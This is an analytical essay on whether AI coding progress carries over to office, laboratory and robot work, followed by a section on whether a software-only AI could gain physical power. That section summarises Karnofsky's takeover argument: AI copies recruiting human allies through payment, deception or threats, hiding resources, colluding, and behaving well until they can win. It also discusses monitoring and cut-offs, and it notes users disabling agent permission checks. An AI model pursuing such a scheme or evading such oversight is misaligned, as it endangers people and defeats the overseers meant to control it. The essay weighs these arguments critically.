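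When Aryabumi and colleagues made the models about six times larger, scores for coding and factual knowledge nearly tripled, while reasoning improved by only 5% to 9%. So even when a change improves every skill, the gain in coding can be a misleading guide to the size of the gains elsewhere.

The largest of these models had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The experiments also cover only the first stage of training, whereas coding agents get much of their practice later, on tasks graded by pass-or-fail tests. Ivanov and colleagues cite the 8.2% as a reason to expect coding agents to handle general business tasks. But if training on code led their Odoo agent to treat working code as a finished job, it may also lead agents to make the same mistake in other kinds of work.

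### One factor behind most scores

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor in models' test scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum accounted for about half the variation and gave positive, fairly similar weights to tests of programming, science, mathematics and computer-aided design, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.

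Epoch AI also compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. Similarly, children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. But a correlation doesn't reveal its cause. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores would look much the same if developers had to work on each ability separately and did so because customers wanted them all.

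The second weighted sum provides a little evidence that improving different skills takes separate work. Models that rank high on it are good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively weak at video and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the bottom five. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and the analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which could have hidden other differences.

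A better test would use a task unlike anything in training, though outsiders rarely know what a model has seen. One candidate is learning from experience, which Epoch AI tests by having models play a complex board game repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign of such learning in July 2026, when the best model already scored 56% on a test of rebuilding real programs from scratch. One game is weak evidence, but learning from experience is important in any office job.

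*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single scale of difficulty can't fit both people and AI models, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. A model may therefore write a program that would take an expert a day, yet fail at something a child can do.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares progress across fields using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

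To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes on tasks of different lengths. With the average slope that METR found for software, the curve is approximately

success rate = 1 / (1 + 1.82^d)

where d is the number of times the horizon must double to equal the length of the task. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks (d = 1) and 14% of eight-hour tasks (d = 3). It would reach 90% only on tasks of about five minutes, so the horizon is a poor guide to what a model can do reliably.

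METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine benchmarks. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. When models operated websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put this work about two years behind. Inaccurate clicking explained many of the failures on OSWorld, the desktop test, but probably not those on WebArena, where agents can read a page's structure as text.

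The software time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon for Tesla's driving software, the only physical system in the comparison, doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. Over five years, those rates would multiply the software horizon by more than 600 and the driving horizon by eight.

Models have since become much better at using a screen. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reported that the best model at the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, compared with about 73% for people. Leading models now score around 80%. But time horizons on software tasks have also grown. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the best model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is the most its tasks can reliably measure.

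A rough calculation suggests that the gap hasn't narrowed. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. If METR's curve for software also applied to these tasks, and each took the median time, the model's horizon would be about 20 minutes, nearly 50 times shorter than 16 hours. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

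Even the software trend is based on few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. METR also warns that the time horizon describes work a new hire or outside contractor could do, not the work of someone with years of experience at the company.

### More code, but not many more releases

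A model can be good at a task without making the final result much better. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far AI's gains in programming reach finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to identify when each developer adopted an AI tool.

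The study compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been less reliable, because many who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for early tools that complete a line as the programmer types and for agents that work under the programmer's supervision. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request asks for changes to be included in the project.

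| Increase in weekly activity | Line completion | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The paper mainly compares a 180% increase in commits with a 30% increase in releases. Each figure is a sum over generations of tools, but the two don't cover quite the same generations. The 180% includes 34 percentage points from agents that work unsupervised, whose effect on releases the researchers couldn't measure. Excluding those agents, the increase in commits is 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

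People may also adopt a tool just before a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the 109%. The estimate for releases is less certain. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, and it varies from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for the other two products.

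The pattern is similar in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall. The additional apps may be worse, or people may not have the time to find and try them.

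Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall in releases to the work people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code can do little to replace that work. By their estimates, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%. But they fitted their model to line completion alone. Supervised agents produced more commits and pull requests than the model predicted, probably because agents also help with later stages, so better agents could shrink the shortfall.

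The study shows that a large gain in one stage of work can produce a small gain in the result, even in software, where agents have the best feedback. It can't show that office output would rise by the same fraction. Some office work has fewer stages between the code and the result. For example, nobody needs to publish the design studio's script, which is useful as soon as it finds the unpaid invoices. The study would miss this benefit because it doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use.

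### Office work

A higher coding score should raise expectations most for office tasks that an agent can do through files, databases and APIs. GPT-5's faulty commands in the Odoo study are the kind of mistake that better programming skill would fix.

Progress in coding should raise expectations less for long on-screen tasks, where agents have improved quickly but started far behind. It should raise them least for following company policy, since an agent can write code that correctly implements the wrong rule. AI companies now sell their coding agents to office workers, so they have good reason to train for these weaknesses directly. If they do, scores on office tasks may keep rising with coding scores even if training on one doesn't improve the other.

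### Laboratory work

Better coding should help laboratories connect instruments faster, write fewer faulty control programs and analyze measurements better. It is a much weaker reason to expect more discoveries. METR's comparison includes no laboratory work, so it provides no laboratory trend to extrapolate.

If models improve mainly at what developers train them for, laboratory work could also lag behind coding. A developer can run millions of programming exercises cheaply, while each round of a real experiment uses up materials and may take a day. Simulators can help, but only with effects that somebody has included, and they might leave out effects such as foam in a pipette.

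### Robot work

Robot programs have recently improved along with coding models, sometimes dramatically, as in a test of fitting a nut onto a peg. But the newer model in that test may also have been better at interpreting images or planning, so the result doesn't show that better coding caused the improvement.

A rise in coding scores is therefore a good reason to retest a robot on tasks where it has reliable basic movements and can stop while the model revises its program. It is weaker evidence of progress in pouring liquids, where programs have done worse than learned control, or in operating machines that can't wait. The slow progress in driving is a better guide to tasks where a machine has to respond correctly the first time and can't try again, as a robot arm can after dropping a hinge.

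## Could an AI that acts only through software gain power over the physical world?

An AI system can have physical effects without being good at operating machines, because it can pay people who are. An agent with access to a bank account could already order furniture parts online. Lasting power would mean controlling factories, land and machines that nobody could easily take back. Nobody has tested whether an AI could gain that kind of control, so the evidence consists mostly of arguments. There are good arguments that a capable AI could plan it, but weaker ones that the people who own the land and machines would let it happen.

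### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He asks whether AI systems could overpower humanity and leaves aside why they would want to. He assumes they can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, but not that they are cleverer than people.

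There would be a great many of them, though, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Working from cost estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The argument then needs three premises:

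1. The copies earn money or influence through work on computers, such as research, programming or trading.
2. Money and influence get them the help of people and machines, and a place to run where nobody will switch them off.
3. From there they expand their physical capacity until they can overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs could get around attempts to switch off their servers by recruiting human allies through payment, promises, deception or threats. The allies would officially own the property the AIs used, so the authorities might not realise what it was for. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. Most of us would worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything here. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that an AI is harmless because it has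 no body, but it doesn't show that such an attack would succeed.

### What intelligence can't hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a similar AI put to good use. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of millions of copies of the AI, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, give people directions, and control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory they could also design new equipment for themselves.

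Even so, Amodei doesn't expect them to transform the world in days. He thinks intelligence brings small returns when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells take time to grow, which limits the speed of experiments on them. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He also counts people's laws, habits and clinical trial rules as limits.

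Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments. A LessWrong commenter, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident the limits will hold at all. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much the limits will loosen and how soon.

Physical limits, such as the time concrete takes to set, would slow any AI, but how far other people can limit an AI depends partly on whether it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its makers intended. Amodei's AI respects laws because it is aligned, and he treats unaligned AI as a separate subject. Laws would restrain Karnofsky's hostile AIs only as far as somebody enforced them.

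### Capability compared with power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish it from capability. For instance, an agent might be capable of planning an excellent factory but have no land, money or right to sign a contract.

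Narayanan and Kapoor describe people losing control of AI in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and then that power escapes human control. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. They suggest audits before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs, automatic cut-offs, narrow access rights and actions that people can reverse. They doubt that having a person approve every action would help much, because they expect people to start approving actions without checking them.

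They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this is only a limited objection to Karnofsky's argument, because helping an AI may not be against the helper's interests. For example, someone who leases a warehouse to a paying customer benefits from the rent.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Alexander considers it crucial whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They accept that their thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction. Banks and governments limit AI today, but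 they may not follow the advice to keep doing so, and many users of Claude Code have already switched off its permission checks.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first. This is a fair reply to arguments based on how slowly electricity or computers spread, but a weaker reply to the point about external limits, which could hold however fast the technology improves.

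### Misuse, accidents and the pursuit of power

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. In their answer, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption by companies gives no protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to reorganise around AI as companies do. They argue that safety depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. For biological weapons, they note that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, but admit that governments have been poor at this sort of preparation.

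The argument that a person could misuse AI to gain power over the physical world depends on few of Karnofsky's premises, because a person already has a legal identity, a bank account and the ability to act physically. However, the police can also arrest a person who does this.

An AI needs even less to change the physical world by accident. If the furniture maker's agent orders 4,000 table legs instead of 40, it has done so while pursuing only its assigned task. It has no reason to hide the order, so the damage depends mostly on how soon she notices. In 2026, some agents got into outside systems without authorization, which shows that limits on digital access can fail, but controlling a factory takes much more than breaking into a computer.

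Only a scenario in which an AI deliberately pursued power would depend on all three premises, and it would also require people to overlook or tolerate the AI's actions until it succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about attackers applies here too, because an AI seeking power would have no more reason than a criminal to wait for companies to reorganise.

### Would the helpers notice?

Karnofsky assumes that allies could keep the secret and that their property could go undetected, but he tests neither assumption. Whether they hold probably depends on scale. A machinist who receives a drawing and a payment has little reason to wonder who sent them. But anyone building a factory has to deal with landowners, planning officials, a power company, suppliers and a large workforce, and several of them will want to know who the customer is.

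Suppose, with invented numbers, that each helper has a 1% chance of discovering the truth and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is

0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of helpers. With 100 helpers it is 37%, and with 500 it is less than 1%. Real helpers aren't independent, since they talk to each other and may share a reason to keep quiet. The calculation still shows why secrecy and size are hard to combine.

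Even if someone discovered and reported the AIs' attempt to gain power, governments might not stop it. Karnofsky suggests that once the AIs had enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Even before that, people might see that the AIs were gathering resources without knowing how dangerous they were, and people have tolerated ambiguous threats before.

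Investigators could also trace payments. Since banks check who owns each account, this would lead them to somebody they could question. Whether they would then find the AI depends on what that person knew and was willing to say. Karnofsky doesn't discuss how often investigators succeed at this, and without such evidence it would be rash to assume that they always or never would.

### How fast could factories multiply?

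*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), by two researchers at the research organisation Forethought, is the most quantitative treatment of the third premise. It describes how physical production might grow once AI can do all thinking work. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. People might wear phones with cameras and microphones, for example, and get advice as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold. Bringing workers closer to the level of the best would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double it again. These multiply to 12, which they round down. Even the rounded figure is generous, because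 the best companies owe some of their lead to better equipment and many office workers may not want manual jobs. The stage also depends on workers agreeing to wear the sensors and follow the advice.

In the second stage, robots build more robots and the factories that make them. To estimate how long the first doubling would take, Davidson and Hadshar divide the value of the buildings and equipment in US manufacturing by the value that manufacturers add in a year:

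5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(The paper gives both amounts in billions of dollars, apparently a misprint for trillions, but the ratio is the same.) They shorten this to a year or less because AI would run the factories better. Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and building one much faster costs far more. Allowing for this, and for savings on human planning and design work, they again estimate about a year.

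Both methods assume robots that can do any manual task as well as a person, which today's robots can't. The ratio also counts all factories as able to make machines, though many make food or paper, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that new factories would need. The estimate in the paper's main text is roughly a year, but one passage in the appendix gives "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

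The growth would then speed up, because making more robots teaches people and AI systems how to make them more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the pace of growth doubles. If each step takes half as long as the one before, the total time is close to

2 × doublings per step × length of first doubling

The table applies this to a billionfold increase, from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to the number that they think the Earth could power.

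| Doublings before the pace doubles | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 18 years |
| 5 | about 10 years | about 30 years |

The range is wide, and the early doublings take most of the time, which is when people would have the best chance to intervene. The later doublings are hard to believe because, with a first doubling of one year and three doublings per step, the last few would take less than a day each. Davidson and Hadshar defend such speeds by comparing them with those of animals, since fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. In their third stage, very small machines would build things at comparable rates. The animal examples show that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly, but not that anyone can build a machine that does.

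Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links gives a reason to expect slower growth, because any essential task that robots did badly would hold back the rest. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow type of equipment could have this effect. They doubt that raw materials would run short, because people have found substitutes in the past. But people had decades to find those substitutes, while the economy grew by a few percent a year.

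Fast industrial growth wouldn't by itself give power to an AI. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world* discusses whether an authoritarian government could lose the race to build advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. In that case, a state would own the factories, and an AI would still have to take them from it.

### Do many copies change the answer?

Many copies of an AI help most with work they can divide, such as programming, planning and research. If a factory takes six months to design and twelve to build, a million copies might cut the design to a few days, but the factory would still take about a year to build.

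Copies of an AI would also compete with each other. Karnofsky expects each copy to have the skills of a highly paid scientist or trader, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the price of a task tends to fall sharply once a machine can do it. Several hundred million copies working as programmers couldn't all earn what programmers earn now. Their total income might still be enormous, so this weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it.

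Whether the copies would work together matters more than how many there are. If companies and governments all had AI, their systems might keep each other in check, but Karnofsky argues that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to side with each other against people. If they weren't willing, many AIs working for banks, police forces and rival companies would be looking for any that misbehaved. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly propose having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee the more capable ones.

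### Power that people hand over

In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, companies and governments would put AIs in charge of more and more of the economy, perhaps including robots and weapons, because it was profitable. The AIs wouldn't have to acquire much in secret, and they would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning. Checks by banks, suspicious builders and slow construction would matter much less, since people would have built and connected the equipment themselves.

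Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents to discourage companies from giving up too much control. Where competition leads companies to neglect safety, they expect regulation to restore it, as it did in mining, meatpacking and aviation by making companies bear the cost of their accidents. This is a good answer to careless or unreliable AI, but it is less convincing against an AI that behaves well while it waits for a chance to gain power, because such an AI would cause few accidents for anyone to learn from. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has distinct dynamics. Yet the military is where an AI would need the least help to gain physical power, and where rival governments may feel the most pressure to give it that power.
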